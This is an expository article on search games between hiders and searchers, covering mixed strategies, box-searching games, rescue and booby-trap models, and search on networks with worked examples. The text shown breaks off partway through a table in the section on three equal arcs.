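# Search games between predators and prey: the theory, its solutions and its use in computer security

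## What a search game is

A search game is a mathematical model of hide-and-seek. A searcher tries to find a hider, the hider tries to avoid being found, and neither sees the other until the search ends. The theory developed in operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning practical operations, and early researchers had submarines and secret weapons factories in mind. Biologists now use it to study where prey should hide and how predators should look for them. Computer security researchers use it to study how defenders should hunt for intruders.

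### The parts of the game

Every search game has a search space, the set of places where the hider may be. The simplest is a collection of separate hiding places, usually called boxes, which the searcher inspects one at a time. Each inspection is called a look. In other games the space is a network of points joined by arcs, each with a length, and the hider may be anywhere along an arc. The space can also be an open region, such as a field or a stretch of sea.

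Shmuel Gal, one of the founders of the field, sets out the standard rules for search games on networks and in regions in the opening chapter of Alpern, Fokkink and colleagues' *Search Theory* (2013). The searcher follows any continuous path at a speed of at most 1. The hider is either mobile or immobile, and an immobile hider stays in the place it chose at the start. Neither player learns anything about the other's movements until the distance between them shrinks to a fixed discovery radius, when the searcher captures the hider. On a network the radius is zero, so the searcher has to reach the hider's exact point.

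Box games use a detection probability instead of a radius. In *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, Lidbetter (2025) gives each box a probability that a searcher who looks there will find the target if it is there. If that probability is below 1, a searcher who finds nothing in a box cannot rule it out.

Some authors vary the rule that neither player knows what the other is doing. Norris (1962), in *Studies in Search for a Conscious Evader*, lets the hider watch each of the searcher's looks and move before the next one. *Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the Seeker's Route* (2026) studies a hider who partly knows where the searcher will go.

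The last element of a search game is the payoff, a number that one player wants to raise and the other to lower. In the classical games it is the capture time, the time until the searcher finds the hider. According to *Quiz Show Games* (2026), most of the literature still minimises time or cost, and a smaller part maximises the probability of finding the target. Probability is the natural choice when the searcher may run out of time, as when a predator can make only k looks before dark. For such a game, *A Normal Form Game Model of Search and Pursuit* (Alpern and Lee, 2018) sets the payoff to 1 if the searcher finds and catches the hider and 0 otherwise, so the average payoff is the overall probability of capture.

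### Why a predictable player loses

The standard search game is a zero-sum game: whatever one player gains, the other loses. Norris explains this with a moonshiner in the hills of Tennessee, whose illegal still earns one unit a day, and a federal agent who wants those earnings to be as small as possible. A single number, the moonshiner's expected profit, then describes the result for both of them. (The scores of 1 and 0 in Alpern and Lee's game add up to 1, not to zero. Subtracting a half from each player's score fixes that and changes nobody's preferences.)

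A pure strategy is a complete plan that leaves nothing to chance. For an immobile hider, it is a place. For the searcher, it is a route or a sequence of places to look, and the sequence may have to be infinite if the searcher can look in the right place and still miss the hider. A mixed strategy chooses among pure strategies at random with fixed probabilities.

*Being hunted* (Lidbetter, 2015) shows how much a fugitive can gain by choosing her hiding place at random. She hides in Edinburgh or Glasgow and cannot leave. The hunter needs one day to search each city and always finds her if she is there. If she chooses Glasgow because she likes it, and the hunter knows of this preference, he searches there first and finds her after one day. If she tosses a coin instead, he is equally likely to find her after one day or two, an average of 1.5 days, whichever city he searches first. With 100 cities,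 choosing at random raises her worst-case average from one day to about 50.

The hunter also does worse if he is predictable. If he always starts in Glasgow and she knows it, she goes to Edinburgh and lasts two full days. If he searches 100 cities in a fixed order that she knows, she picks the last one and lasts 100 days. If he shuffles the order, she lasts 50.5 days on average wherever she hides, because a city's average position in a shuffled list of n is (n + 1)/2.

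Game theorists judge a strategy by what it guarantees against an opponent who has worked it out. A fugitive who always picks Glasgow does well only against a hunter who doesn't know this. A mixed strategy still works against a hunter who knows it, because knowing the probabilities doesn't reveal which place the fugitive picked.

In the 100-city game the fugitive can guarantee herself an average of at least 50.5 days, and the hunter can guarantee that she gets no more. This is the value of the game, the average payoff that each player can guarantee by playing optimally. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that every zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies has a value. Many search games fall outside the theorem because the searcher can choose from infinitely many routes or sequences of looks. Bram (1963), in *A 2-Player N-Region Search Game*, proved that the box game in which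 a look can miss the hider still has a value. Gal proved that search games on networks and in regions also have one. In those games the searcher always has an optimal mixed strategy, but the hider may have only strategies that come arbitrarily close to optimal.

The value is useful even when the hider is not an opponent. *Quiz Show Games* describes a search and rescue game in which the target is a lost hiker who wants to be found, and each location carries some risk of disabling the rescuer. Treating the hiding place as an opponent's choice still makes sense, because the value is then the probability of rescue that the searcher can guarantee wherever the hiker is.

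### Two burrows and one look

A small example shows how to find the optimal probabilities. A prey animal has two burrows, a shallow one and a deep one, and the predator has time for one look. A look into the shallow burrow finds the prey for certain if it is there. A look into the deep burrow finds it only half the time. Finding means catching here, and the payoff is the probability that the predator succeeds:

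| | Prey in shallow burrow | Prey in deep burrow |
|---|---|---|
| Predator looks in shallow burrow | 1 | 0 |
| Predator looks in deep burrow | 0 | 1/2 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the prey always uses the deep burrow, the predator looks there. The prey would then do better in the shallow one, but the predator would follow, and the prey would do better to move back.

Now let the prey use the shallow burrow with probability h. A look there succeeds with probability h, and a look into the deep burrow succeeds with probability (1 − h)/2. A predator that has learned h picks whichever is larger. As h rises from 0 to 1, the chance in the shallow burrow climbs from 0 to 1 and the chance in the deep burrow falls from 1/2 to 0, so the larger of the two is at its lowest where the lines cross:

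h = (1 − h)/2, which gives h = 1/3.

At that point either look succeeds with probability 1/3. The prey has made the predator indifferent between the two, so the predator cannot improve its chances by favoring one.

The predator's best mixture is found the same way. Suppose it looks in the shallow burrow with probability s. It then catches prey in the shallow burrow with probability s and prey in the deep burrow with probability (1 − s)/2. Both probabilities equal 1/3 when s = 1/3. The prey can keep the probability of capture down to 1/3 and the predator can guarantee 1/3, so the value of the game is 1/3. Lidbetter (2022), in *An Introduction to Search Games*, uses this shortcut to solve a harder game. If each player's mixture leaves the other indifferent among all options, the two mixtures form an equilibrium.

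Either animal can do worse if it departs from these mixtures. Prey that always uses the deep burrow, which looks safer, is caught half the time instead of a third of the time. Prey that tosses a fair coin is also caught half the time, because the predator then looks only in the shallow burrow. A predator that always looks in the same place catches nothing, and one that tosses a fair coin succeeds only a quarter of the time if the prey stays in the deep burrow.

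The prey is usually in the burrow where looks often fail, so the predator spends two looks out of three there. Against an optimal predator, the prey runs the same risk in either burrow, but it still needs to keep to exactly 1/3. If it drifts away from 1/3, the predator has a reason to change its own behaviour, and the risk goes up.

The calculation extends to any number of places when the searcher has one look. Here pᵢ is the chance that a look into place i succeeds if the hider is there, and hᵢ is the probability that the hider uses place i. According to Alpern and Lee, the hider should make hᵢpᵢ the same for every place, so hᵢ = λ/pᵢ, where λ = 1/(1/p₁ + … + 1/pₙ). The value of the game is also λ. (A misprint in their paper omits the reciprocal from the definition of λ.) For the burrows the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, so the value is again 1/3.

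The indifference method does not always apply. If the predator can look twice, it checks both burrows. The prey should then always choose the deep one, where it escapes half the time, rather than mix between the two.

### Search, pursuit and one-sided search

A search game ends when the players come into view of each other, which is when a pursuit game begins. Alpern and Lee note that different people have traditionally studied the two, using different techniques. Pursuit games are usually games of perfect information, in which each player knows the full state of play. Mathematicians solve them in pure strategies using methods based on differential equations, whereas search games typically need mixed strategies.

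The difference comes from what the players can conceal. When a fox chases a rabbit across an open field, the best next step for each depends on where both of them are, which both can see. A secret plan to turn left gains the rabbit little, because the fox sees the turn and responds. Before the chase, the fox does not know which burrow the rabbit has chosen, but it can learn this if the rabbit always uses the same one. Many real encounters contain both phases, and *Succession of hide–seek and pursuit–evasion at heterogeneous locations*, by Gal and the biologist Jérôme Casas, combined them in a single game in 2014.

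Search games also differ from the older theory of one-sided search, in which the target does not respond to the searcher. That theory came out of the US Navy's campaign against German submarines in the Second World War. *Search Games* (Hohzaki, 2016) recounts that Bernard Koopman and his successors took as given the probability of the target being in each place and asked how to divide a limited search effort among those places. This was reasonable while submarines were slow compared with the forces that hunted them. Once submarines became more mobile, it was natural to treat the target as a competitor with plans of its own.

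### A short history

Histories often trace search games to the last chapter of Rufus Isaacs's *Differential Games* (1965), which also dealt with pursuit and which posed the problem of a monster looking for a princess in a dark room. The idea is a few years older. Lidbetter points to Joseph Bram's box game, which Bram wrote up for the US Navy's Operations Evaluation Group in January 1963. Norris's MIT report is dated September 1962, four months earlier. Norris was thinking of a treaty inspector who visits possible weapons factories, and could not find any earlier paper on the theory of two-sided search. However, Hohzaki mentions that Morse and Kimball's 1951 textbook on operations research had applied game theory to a related problem, in which aircraft guard a strait against submarines.

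Isaacs's formulation was very general, and Gal turned it into a theory. In 1979 he formally introduced search games on networks, with immobile and mobile hiders, and in 1980 he published the first book on the subject. *The Theory of Search Games and Rendezvous*, which Steve Alpern and Gal published in 2003, extended that book and added the opposite problem, in which two players who have lost each other both want to meet.

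From 2011, Alpern, Gal and Casas adapted search games to predators and prey. By then the games also interested people outside mathematics. *Search Theory* reports that Alpern's yearly workshop in London at first drew only mathematicians, but that computer scientists, biologists and the occasional management scientist eventually equalled them in number.

### Assumptions that recur

Nearly all of this work makes four assumptions. The first is that the players' interests are directly opposed. This holds for animals if the only outcomes are capture and escape, even though the rabbit could lose its life and the fox only a meal. The fox wants the probability of capture to be as high as possible, the rabbit wants it as low as possible, and how strongly each cares does not affect the best strategies. The assumption no longer holds when hunting or hiding has drawbacks of its own, such as energy use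 or lost feeding time, because a loss to one animal is then not a gain to the other. Another assumption is that there are only two players. *A stochastic game model of searching predators and hiding prey* (2019) justifies this for cases where both predators and prey are very sparse. Where prey is plentiful, a predator can give up on one animal and try another.

Both players are also assumed to know every hiding place and, on a network, every arc and its length. Gal treats searching an unknown network as a separate problem, equivalent to finding the way out of a maze.

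Search games also make assumptions about what the players know. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) gives every box a known search time and detection probability, much as Bram and Norris did sixty years earlier. Games with a limited number of looks usually assume that the searcher knows the limit. These are strong assumptions to make about a predator such as a fox. Alpern and Lee relax one of them in a small game with two places and two periods. The players begin with only a distribution of possible capture probabilities, and they lower their estimate of the capture probability at a place after each escape from it.

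Finally, the players must be able to randomise. A person can do this with a coin or a table of random digits, but people are bad at making random choices unaided. Lidbetter describes two fugitives on the British television series *Hunted*, in which professional investigators track members of the public. The pair lasted only a few days because an investigator spotted a pattern in their behaviour and predicted which bus route they would take.

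## Searching separate hiding places one at a time

The predator in the burrow example had time for only one look. A searcher who can keep looking until it finds the hider has to choose an order, which matters when some places take longer to search than others. In the standard box game, the hider stays in one of n boxes, and opening box i has a cost cᵢ in time, energy or money. The searcher tries to minimize the expected total cost of finding the hider, and the hider tries to maximize it. Moving between boxes has no cost in this game, but *A Hide and Seek Game with Traveling Cost* (Kikuta, 1990) adds one for the distance travelled.

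### Why the expensive box usually comes first

Suppose for now that opening the right box always reveals the hider. Box A costs 1 to open and box B costs 3. If the hider chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, the searcher should open A first. The search then costs 1 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 2.5, whereas opening B first costs 3.5 on average. But a hider who expects the searcher to start with A will hide in B, and every search will then cost 4.

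The hider's best plan is to choose each box with probability proportional to its cost, here 1/4 for the cheap box and 3/4 for the expensive one. Both orders then cost the same on average:

- cheap box first: 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 4 = 13/4
- expensive box first: 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 4 = 13/4

If the searcher opens the expensive box first with probability s, finding a hider in the cheap box costs 4s + (1 − s) = 1 + 3s on average, and finding one in the expensive box costs 3s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − s. Both averages equal 13/4 when s = 3/4. Each player can guarantee 13/4, so that is the value of the game.

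Starting with the expensive box three times out of four offsets that box's advantage as a hiding place. The searcher always incurs the cost of opening the box that contains the hider, and can control only how much it wastes on the empty one. A hider in the expensive box therefore costs at least 3 to find, so that box is the better hiding place unless the searcher wastes little before opening it. If the searcher chose its first box with a fair coin, finding the hider would cost 3.5 on average in the expensive box and only 2.5 in the cheap one.

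The hider's rule works for any number of boxes. Write C for the total cost of all the boxes, so that the hider uses box i with probability cᵢ/C. Suppose the searcher opens box i and then box j, and consider swapping them. The swap saves cᵢ if the hider is in box j and adds cⱼ if the hider is in box i. The expected saving is cᵢ × cⱼ/C and the expected extra cost is cⱼ × cᵢ/C, so the swap changes nothing. A series of such swaps turns any order into any other, which means that all orders cost the same:

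value = (c₁² + … + cₙ² + C²) / 2C

For costs of 1 and 3 this is (10 + 16)/8 = 13/4, as before.

The searcher needs a mixture that costs this much wherever the hider is. Lidbetter's 2025 review gives a neat one, which Condon and colleagues found in 2009. Imagine the boxes in a circle. The searcher picks a starting box with probability proportional to its cost and goes round clockwise from there. With three boxes that cost 1, 2 and 3, the plan looks like this:

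| Order of search | Probability | Cost if hider is in box 1 | Cost if hider is in box 2 | Cost if hider is in box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1/3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1/2 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Average | | 25/6 | 25/6 | 25/6 |

The hider has no other optimal strategy, but the searcher often has several. In *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game*, Bui, Lidbetter and Lin (2023) showed that when all boxes take the same time to search, the searcher can play optimally with a single coin toss. The hunter with 100 cities can list them in any order and toss a coin to decide whether to start at the top or the bottom. He reaches the city in position i on day i or day 101 − i, so his search takes 50.5 days on average, the same as with a full shuffle.

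A similar solution exists when the searcher must find k objects in k different boxes. The hider picks each set of k boxes with probability proportional to the product of their costs. The searcher picks a set in the same way and opens those boxes first, then the rest in random order. For two objects in the boxes above, the hider uses boxes 2 and 3 with probability 6/11, boxes 1 and 3 with probability 3/11 and boxes 1 and 2 with probability 2/11. The value is 6 − 6/11, or about 5.45, so the searcher usually opens all three boxes. According to Lidbetter, the searcher gains nothing by changing its plan after it finds the first object.

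### Looks that can miss

Now suppose looking in box i finds a hider there only with probability qᵢ, so the searcher may have to open the same box many times.

If the searcher knows the hiding probabilities, its best reply follows a rule that the statistician David Blackwell discovered. At every step, the searcher opens the box with the highest chance of success per unit of cost, pᵢqᵢ/cᵢ, where pᵢ is the current probability that the hider is in box i. After each failure, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' theorem. Suppose two boxes of equal cost are equally likely to contain the hider, and a look into the right box finds the hider half the time. A failed look into box 1 lowers its probability to 1/3 and raises that of box 2 to 2/3, so the searcher looks in box 2 next. If that look also fails, both probabilities return to 1/2.

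This return to the starting point makes the game easy to solve when every box has the same detection probability q. A failed round through all the boxes gives the searcher no information about which one the hider is in. The hider can therefore still choose boxes with probability proportional to cost, and the searcher can repeat its randomly chosen order until it succeeds. On average the searcher makes (1 − q)/q failed rounds, each of which costs C. With costs of 1 and 3 and q = 1/2, the searcher makes an average of one failed round at a cost of 4, which raises the value from 13/4 to 29/4.

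Imperfect looks can also remove the searcher's need to randomise. Bui and colleagues consider this useful in military operations, where it is hard to justify a random decision when lives are at stake. They proved that when all boxes have the same cost and the same q, a single fixed sequence is optimal if q is at most 1/2, and no fixed sequence is optimal if q is higher. At q = 1/2, the searcher can go through the boxes once in order and then in reverse order in every later round. The last box in the first round is then first in all the others, which exactly makes up for the delay. When q is above 1/2, the first round matters too much for later rounds to compensate.

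The pattern is less regular when the costs are unequal. For two boxes that cost 1 and 4 to search, an optimal fixed sequence exists when q is at most 0.5 and when q is 0.8, but not when q is between 0.553 and 0.723.

The game becomes much harder when the detection probabilities differ. The hider can make every box equally attractive for the first look by using box i with probability proportional to cᵢ/qᵢ, but this equalising rule is only sometimes optimal. Lidbetter gives an example with two boxes of cost 1, where a look succeeds with probability 1/2 in box 1 and 15/16 in box 2. The equalising rule puts the hider in box 1 with probability 15/23, or about 65%. Any best reply by the searcher then takes at least 2.53 looks on average to find a hider in box 1, but at most 2.33 to find one in box 2. The hider should therefore use box 1 more often, and the optimal probability is 15/19, or about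 79%.

In this example, an optimal searcher always looks in box 1 first. It then looks in box 2 with probability 16/19, and otherwise looks in box 1 once more before turning to box 2. After that, it looks four times in box 1 for every look in box 2. The value of the game is 142/57, about 2.49 looks. The equalising rule would have guaranteed the hider about 2.46 looks, only about 1% less.

### What holds in general, and how to compute a solution

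Clarkson, Lin and Glazebrook (2022), in *A Classical Search Game in Discrete Locations*, proved that for any search costs and any detection probabilities below 1, both players have optimal strategies, and the hider must use every box with positive probability, even one with a low search cost and a high detection probability. If the hider never used a box, the searcher's best reply would never open it, and a hider who went there would never be found. Adding a box therefore always raises the value of the game. They also proved that an optimal searcher makes the expected cost the same wherever the hider is.

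Their main result is that the searcher never needs to mix more than n of the infinitely many possible sequences. Each of these can follow Blackwell's rule and break ties between boxes using one fixed order of preference. There are only n! such orders, so anyone who knows an optimal hiding strategy can find an optimal one for the searcher by solving a finite game. The same method tests whether a proposed hiding strategy is optimal.

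The hider may have many optimal strategies. Clarkson and colleagues describe a game with two boxes. Box 1 has a search cost of 1 and a detection probability of 0.4, and box 2 has a search cost of 0.6 and a detection probability of 0.64. The searcher can repeat the sequence 1, 2, 1, which costs 3.0625 on average whichever box the hider is in. Any probability of hiding in box 1 between 8/11 and 40/49 is optimal for the hider.

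This still leaves the problem of finding an optimal hiding strategy in the first place. Clarkson and Lin solve it numerically in *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations*. Their algorithm starts with a short list of search sequences and repeats three steps:

1. Solve the game as if the searcher could use only the sequences on the list. This gives a set of hiding probabilities and an upper bound on the true value, because the searcher has fewer options than in the real game.
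2. Use Blackwell's rule to find the best reply to those hiding probabilities among all possible sequences. Its expected cost is a lower bound on the true value, because the hider can guarantee at least that much.
3. Add this reply to the list.

The algorithm stops when the two bounds are close enough, and Clarkson and Lin proved that this always happens eventually. The algorithm has to keep each hiding probability above a small minimum. Otherwise it may put the hider in one box for certain. The best reply would then never open any other box, so adding it to the list would be useless.

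Clarkson and Lin tested the method on thousands of random games with costs between 1 and 5 and detection probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. It needed between four and five rounds on average with two boxes, and 73 with eight, to bring the bounds within 0.1% of each other. The equalising rule was exactly optimal for the hider in 43% of games with two boxes but only 7% of games with five. But in 95% of the games it came within 1.8% of the best the hider could do. They did not test an equally simple rule for the searcher.

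They also suggest that the rule goes wrong because it accounts for how likely a look is to succeed, but not for how much the searcher learns from a failure. In the example with detection probabilities of 1/2 and 15/16, a failed look into box 2 almost rules that box out, while a failed look into box 1 is much weaker evidence. The hider should lean towards boxes where failures are uninformative. In 3,049 random two-box games where the equalising rule was not optimal, the best strategy leaned that way in 3,001.

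These results all assume that the searcher has unlimited time. A searcher who may have to stop at an unknown moment might prefer to maximise the chance of finding the hider before then. According to Clarkson and colleagues, Lin and Singham showed in 2016 that a single mixed strategy does this for every possible deadline.

### When the search itself is dangerous

A rescuer who enters unstable buildings after an earthquake may worry more about getting trapped than about time. Lidbetter (2019) solved the search and rescue game described earlier, in which the payoff is the probability of rescue, in *Search and Rescue in the Face of Uncertain Threats*. The rescuer can search location i safely with probability sᵢ, and then she finds anyone who is there. Otherwise the search ends in failure.

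The odds of disaster, (1 − sᵢ)/sᵢ, now take the place of cost. In the worst case, the target is in each location with probability proportional to these odds. The rescuer should choose her first location with the same probabilities and search the rest in random order. With one target, the value is (1 − the product of all the sᵢ) divided by the sum of the odds.

Suppose one building is safe to search with probability 1/2 and another with probability 3/4. The odds of disaster are 1 and 1/3, so the rescuer should enter the more dangerous building first three times out of four. She then succeeds with probability 15/32, or about 47%, wherever the target is. If she always started with the safer building, a target in the dangerous one would have only a 3/8 chance of rescue, because she would have to survive searching both buildings.

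*Quiz Show Games* extends this to searches that achieve something even when they end badly, as when a reconnaissance drone sends back some of its pictures before an enemy shoots it down. In the model, a contestant answers questions in any order she likes. A correct answer wins the main prize for that question and lets her continue, while a wrong answer wins a consolation prize and ends the game. The host divides the main prize money among the questions so as to pay out as little as possible.

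If the consolation prizes are fixed, the contestant should begin with the questions that have the largest ones, in descending order. She should then pick one of the remaining questions, with probability proportional to the odds of a wrong answer, and answer the rest in circular order from there. The host puts no main prize money on the questions in her opening group. This group shrinks as the main prize fund grows relative to the consolation fund. With no consolation prizes, there is no opening group and the game is the same as the rescue game. If the host can also divide up a fixed consolation fund, a formula exists only for some cases in which the main fund is much larger than the consolation fund.

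### Booby traps and buried nuts

In a booby trap game, one player hides something that the other wants to avoid. In *A Booby Trap Game*, Lidbetter and Lin (2024) consider a defender who plants k traps in a field. The attacker knows the number of traps but not their positions, and can take any part of the field but keeps it only if it contains no trap. The defender's best plan is to place each trap at random. An attacker who takes a share x of the field then avoids every trap with probability (1 − x)ᵏ and gains x(1 − x)ᵏ on average, which is largest when x = 1/(k + 1). With one trap, the attacker takes half the field and gains 1/4 of it on average. With two traps, the attacker takes a third and gains 4/27.

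With two or more traps, the attacker does worse if it must take one unbroken stretch, such as part of a circular path. The defender can then space the traps evenly from a random starting point, and the value of the game with k traps is 1/(4k), or 1/8 for two traps.

An earlier version of the game by Lidbetter and Lin uses boxes that contain rewards. Suppose there is one trap and the attacker opens one box. If the attacker chooses each box with probability inversely proportional to its reward, its average reward is the same wherever the trap is. But it may do better to ignore the smallest rewards. With rewards of 6, 3 and 1, using all three boxes guarantees an average of 4/3, because the attacker opens the box worth 1 two-thirds of the time. Using the same method on only the other two boxes guarantees an average of 2.

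A squirrel hiding nuts must choose how deep to bury them as well as where. *A Search Game Model of the Scatter Hoarder's Problem* (2012), by Steve Alpern, Robbert Fokkink, Thomas Lidbetter and the psychologist Nicola Clayton, models this choice as a game. The squirrel stores nuts for the winter, another animal tries to steal them, and the squirrel survives if enough food remains. It can spread its nuts over many sites or bury them deeper at a few. In some cases the best plan includes decoys, which are nuts placed above others at the same site.

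A small example shows how a decoy helps. A squirrel has two nuts, needs one of them to survive, and can dig a total of one metre at two possible sites. The thief can also dig one metre in total. The squirrel can dig one hole a metre deep and put both nuts in it, or dig two holes whose depths add up to a metre and put a nut at the bottom of each.

If the squirrel puts both nuts at the bottom of a single hole, the thief can guess the right site half the time and take both. Adding the two-hole arrangement as an option doesn't help by itself, because a thief who finds a nut at 30 centimetres knows the other is 70 centimetres down at the other site and has just enough digging left to reach it.

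The squirrel does better if it sometimes leaves one nut part of the way down the deep hole. If the thief then finds a nut at 30 centimetres, the other could be at the bottom of the same hole or at the other site, and the thief can reach only one of them. The squirrel should put both nuts in a deep hole at the first site, both in a deep hole at the second, or one at each site, with probability 1/3 each, and choose the depth of the upper nut at random. The thief then gets both nuts only a third of the time.

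## Searching a network for a hider who stays put

Kikuta's version of the box game counts travel between boxes against the searcher, and on a network travel is the only thing that counts. The searcher starts from a fixed point called the root, which both players know, and the payoff is the capture time.

If the network has total length μ, the value of this game lies between μ/2 and μ. The exact value depends on how much of the network the searcher has to cover twice.

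### Loops and dead ends

Suppose the hider picks a point uniformly at random, so that its chance of being in any stretch of the network is proportional to the length of that stretch. By time t the searcher has covered a length of at most t, so it has found the hider with probability at most t/μ, where μ is the total length of the network. The chance that the search is still going on is at least 1 − t/μ. The expected capture time is the area under the graph of this chance against time, which is at least the area of a triangle with height 1 and base μ. So no searcher can get the expected capture time below μ/2 on any network.

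On a circle, the searcher can achieve this bound with a coin toss. If the circle has length 10, a hider 3 units clockwise from the root lasts 3 units of time when the searcher goes clockwise and 7 when it goes anticlockwise, an average of 5. The same trick works on any network with an Eulerian tour, a closed walk that uses every arc exactly once. Such a tour exists when an even number of arcs meet at every node, because the searcher can then leave each node by a new arc every time it arrives by one. A searcher that reaches a point at time t in one direction reaches it no later than μ − t in the other, so the average is at most μ/2. (This relies on the hider staying put, since one that moves could slip into ground the searcher has already covered.)

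Dead ends are worse for the searcher. Take a root with two branches of lengths a and b, so that μ = a + b. The hider should go to the end of a branch, because the searcher passes every other point on the way there. If the searcher tries branch a first, it reaches that end at time a. Otherwise it has to walk back, and reaches the end of branch b at time 2a + b. Now let the hider use the two ends with probabilities a/μ and b/μ. The expected capture time is

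(a/μ) × a + (b/μ) × (2a + b) = (a + b)²/μ = μ.

Starting with branch b gives the same answer. The searcher can also guarantee an average of μ by tossing a fair coin to choose the first branch. If the hider is at the end of branch a, the searcher travels a to reach it, plus 2b half the time for going down branch b and back first, which averages a + b. The average is the same if the hider is at the other end. With branches of lengths 3 and 5, the hider uses the ends with probabilities 3/8 and 5/8, and the value is 8.

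The hider's probabilities are the same as in the box game with search costs a and b, but the searcher's are different. In the box game, if the searcher chose by tossing a fair coin, the hider did better in the box with the higher search cost. Here, searching the wrong branch first adds twice that branch's length to the search. This exactly offsets the difference between the branches, so they are equally good hiding places when the searcher tosses a fair coin.

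Gal showed in 1979 that the value is μ on every tree (a network without loops). The hider again uses only the dead ends. It can choose among them optimally by walking out from the root and, wherever the tree divides, picking a branch with probability proportional to the branch's total length. Game theorists call the resulting probabilities the equal branch density distribution. Suppose an arc of length 4 leads from the root to a dead end R, and an arc of length 1 leads from the root to a fork with dead ends L₁ and L₂ at distances 1 and 2 beyond it. Both branches at the root have total length 4, so the hider uses R with probability 1/2, L₁ with probability 1/6 and L₂ with probability 1/3. A searcher who visits them in that order arrives at times 4, 10 and 13, so the expected time to find the hider is 8, which is the length of the tree.

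The argument that no other search does better uses the density of a region, which is the probability that the hider is there divided by the time needed to search it. If the searcher can visit two regions in either order, it should visit the denser one first, and if their densities are equal the order doesn't matter. The hider has made the densities of the branches equal at every fork, so all searches that finish each branch before leaving it take the same expected time. That time is μ, because such a search and its reverse reach any dead end at times that add up to 2μ.

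The remaining step is to show that the searcher can't gain by leaving a branch early, which Lidbetter does by contradiction. Suppose the best search goes along an arc e to a fork, searches one branch, comes back along e to search some other region C, and then returns along e for the second branch. The two branches are equally dense, so the whole detour to C, including the two walks along e, must have that density too. Otherwise the searcher would gain by making the detour earlier or later. But then C without the two walks is denser than the first branch, so the searcher would have done better to search C before entering e.

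Both players' strategies change if the searcher can choose where to start. *Hide-and-seek games on a tree to which Eulerian networks are attached* gives the value as a + b/2 − r for a tree of length a and radius r, with loops and other Eulerian parts of total length b each attached at a single point. The branches of lengths 3 and 5 form a line of length 8 with radius 4, so the value falls from 8 to 4. The searcher starts at a random end.

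A predator may also have a clue, such as a scent, about where to go. In *Search for an Immobile Hider on a Binary Tree with Unreliable Locational Information*, Alpern and Lidbetter (2023) give the searcher a signal at each fork that points to the correct branch with a known probability p. They assume that the searcher finishes each branch before leaving it. With branches of length 3 and 5 and signals that are correct two times out of three, the hider should use the longer branch with probability 10/13, up from 5/8 without signals. The searcher should take the longer branch regardless of the signal with probability 1/13, and follow the signal otherwise. The value drops from 8 to about 6.85. As p approaches 1, the hider goes as far from the root as it can.

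### The postman's tour

A Chinese postman tour is the shortest closed walk that covers every arc of a network. Its length is μ on an Eulerian network and 2μ on a tree, where it must cover every arc twice. On every other network, its length is between μ and 2μ. Most networks fall into this last group because they have both loops and dead ends.

In the random Chinese postman tour, the searcher picks such a tour and tosses a coin to decide which way round to walk it. The argument for the circle still applies, so the expected capture time is at most half the length of the tour, wherever the hider is. In *Search for an Immobile Hider on a Stochastic Network*, Garrec and Scarsini (2019) use this to show that when all arcs have length 1 and the hider chooses an arc, only trees have a value as high as μ. On any other network of this kind, the tour is at least 2 units shorter than 2μ. They also study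 networks where arcs close at random, like streets blocked by traffic, so a searcher may have to wait or go another way.

The random tour solves the game on trees and Eulerian networks. Gal proved in *On the optimality of a simple strategy for searching graphs* (2000) that the tour is optimal if and only if the network is weakly Eulerian, meaning that it consists of Eulerian pieces connected in a tree-like structure. A network is weakly Eulerian if removing every bridge (an arc whose removal would cut the network in two) leaves an even number of arcs meeting at every node.

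In 2011 Steve Alpern published a new approach to this theory, and Lidbetter's lectures use it to prove that the tour is optimal on every weakly Eulerian network. The proof turns the network into a tree by two kinds of change that never raise the value:

- Glue two nodes together. The hider has the same places to hide, and the searcher can still make every journey it could before, perhaps faster.
- Remove an arc that is at least as long as the best remaining route between its ends. The hider loses some places to hide, and the searcher loses no shortcut.

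Gluing together all the nodes in each Eulerian piece turns every arc in the piece into a loop. Removing half of each loop then leaves a dead end half as long as the loop, and the network becomes a tree. If the bridges have total length μ₁ and everything else has total length μ₂, the tree has length μ₁ + μ₂/2, which is also its value. The original network's value must be at least as high. A postman tour of the original network covers each bridge twice and everything else once, so half its length is also μ₁ + μ₂/2. The searcher can guarantee that time, so it is the value of the original network too.

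The proof also shows where to hide. Take a circle of length 2 with a spike of length 1 attached at the point opposite the root. The tour has length 4, so the value is 2. Gluing the foot of the spike to the root turns the two halves of the circle into loops of length 1, and cutting the loops leaves a tree with dead ends at distances 1/2, 1/2 and 1 from the root. The hider should therefore choose the tip of the spike with probability 1/2 and the middle of each half of the circle with probability 1/4. A searcher who explores the spike on the way round reaches the middle of the first half at time 1/2, the tip at time 2 and the middle of the second half at time 3.5. Another searcher might pass the spike, reach the middle of the second half at time 1.5, then turn back and reach the tip at time 3. Against this hider, both searches take 2 on average.

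### Three equal arcs

The simplest network that is not weakly Eulerian has two nodes, O and A, joined by three arcs of length 1. It has no bridges, and three arcs meet at each node. The total length is 3, but a postman who starts at O has to walk one arc twice to get home, so his shortest tour has length 4. So the value is between 3/2 and 2.

The searcher can easily do better than the tour, because it does not have to return to its starting point. It can walk to A along a random arc, return to O along another and go back to A along the last. If the hider is at distance x from A, the searcher finds it at time 1 − x, 1 + x or 3 − x, depending on whether it searches the hider's arc first, second or third. The average time is (5 − x)/3, which is at most 5/3.

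This search is slowest when the hider is very close to A. The searcher may walk right past the hider's arc when it first reaches A, and come back two units of time later. It can guard against this by sometimes looking a little way into an arc before committing itself to another. Pavlović (1993), in *Search Game on an Odd Number of Arcs with Immobile Hider*, solved the game, which had been open since 1980, for any odd number of equal arcs. With three, the searcher's plan is as follows:

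1. Walk to A along a random arc.
2. Go a distance y into a second arc and turn back to A.
3. Walk to O along the third arc.
4. Finish the second arc from O.

The searcher chooses y at random, so that the probability of y being at most z is 1/2 + eᶻ/4 for z between 0 and ln 2, which is about 0.69. At z = 0 this is already 3/4, so three times out of four the searcher skips the detour. The capture time depends on the arc the hider is on:

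| Hider's arc | Capture time |
|---|---|
| The one the searcher walks first | 1 − x |
| The one with the detour, if y is at least x | 1 + x |
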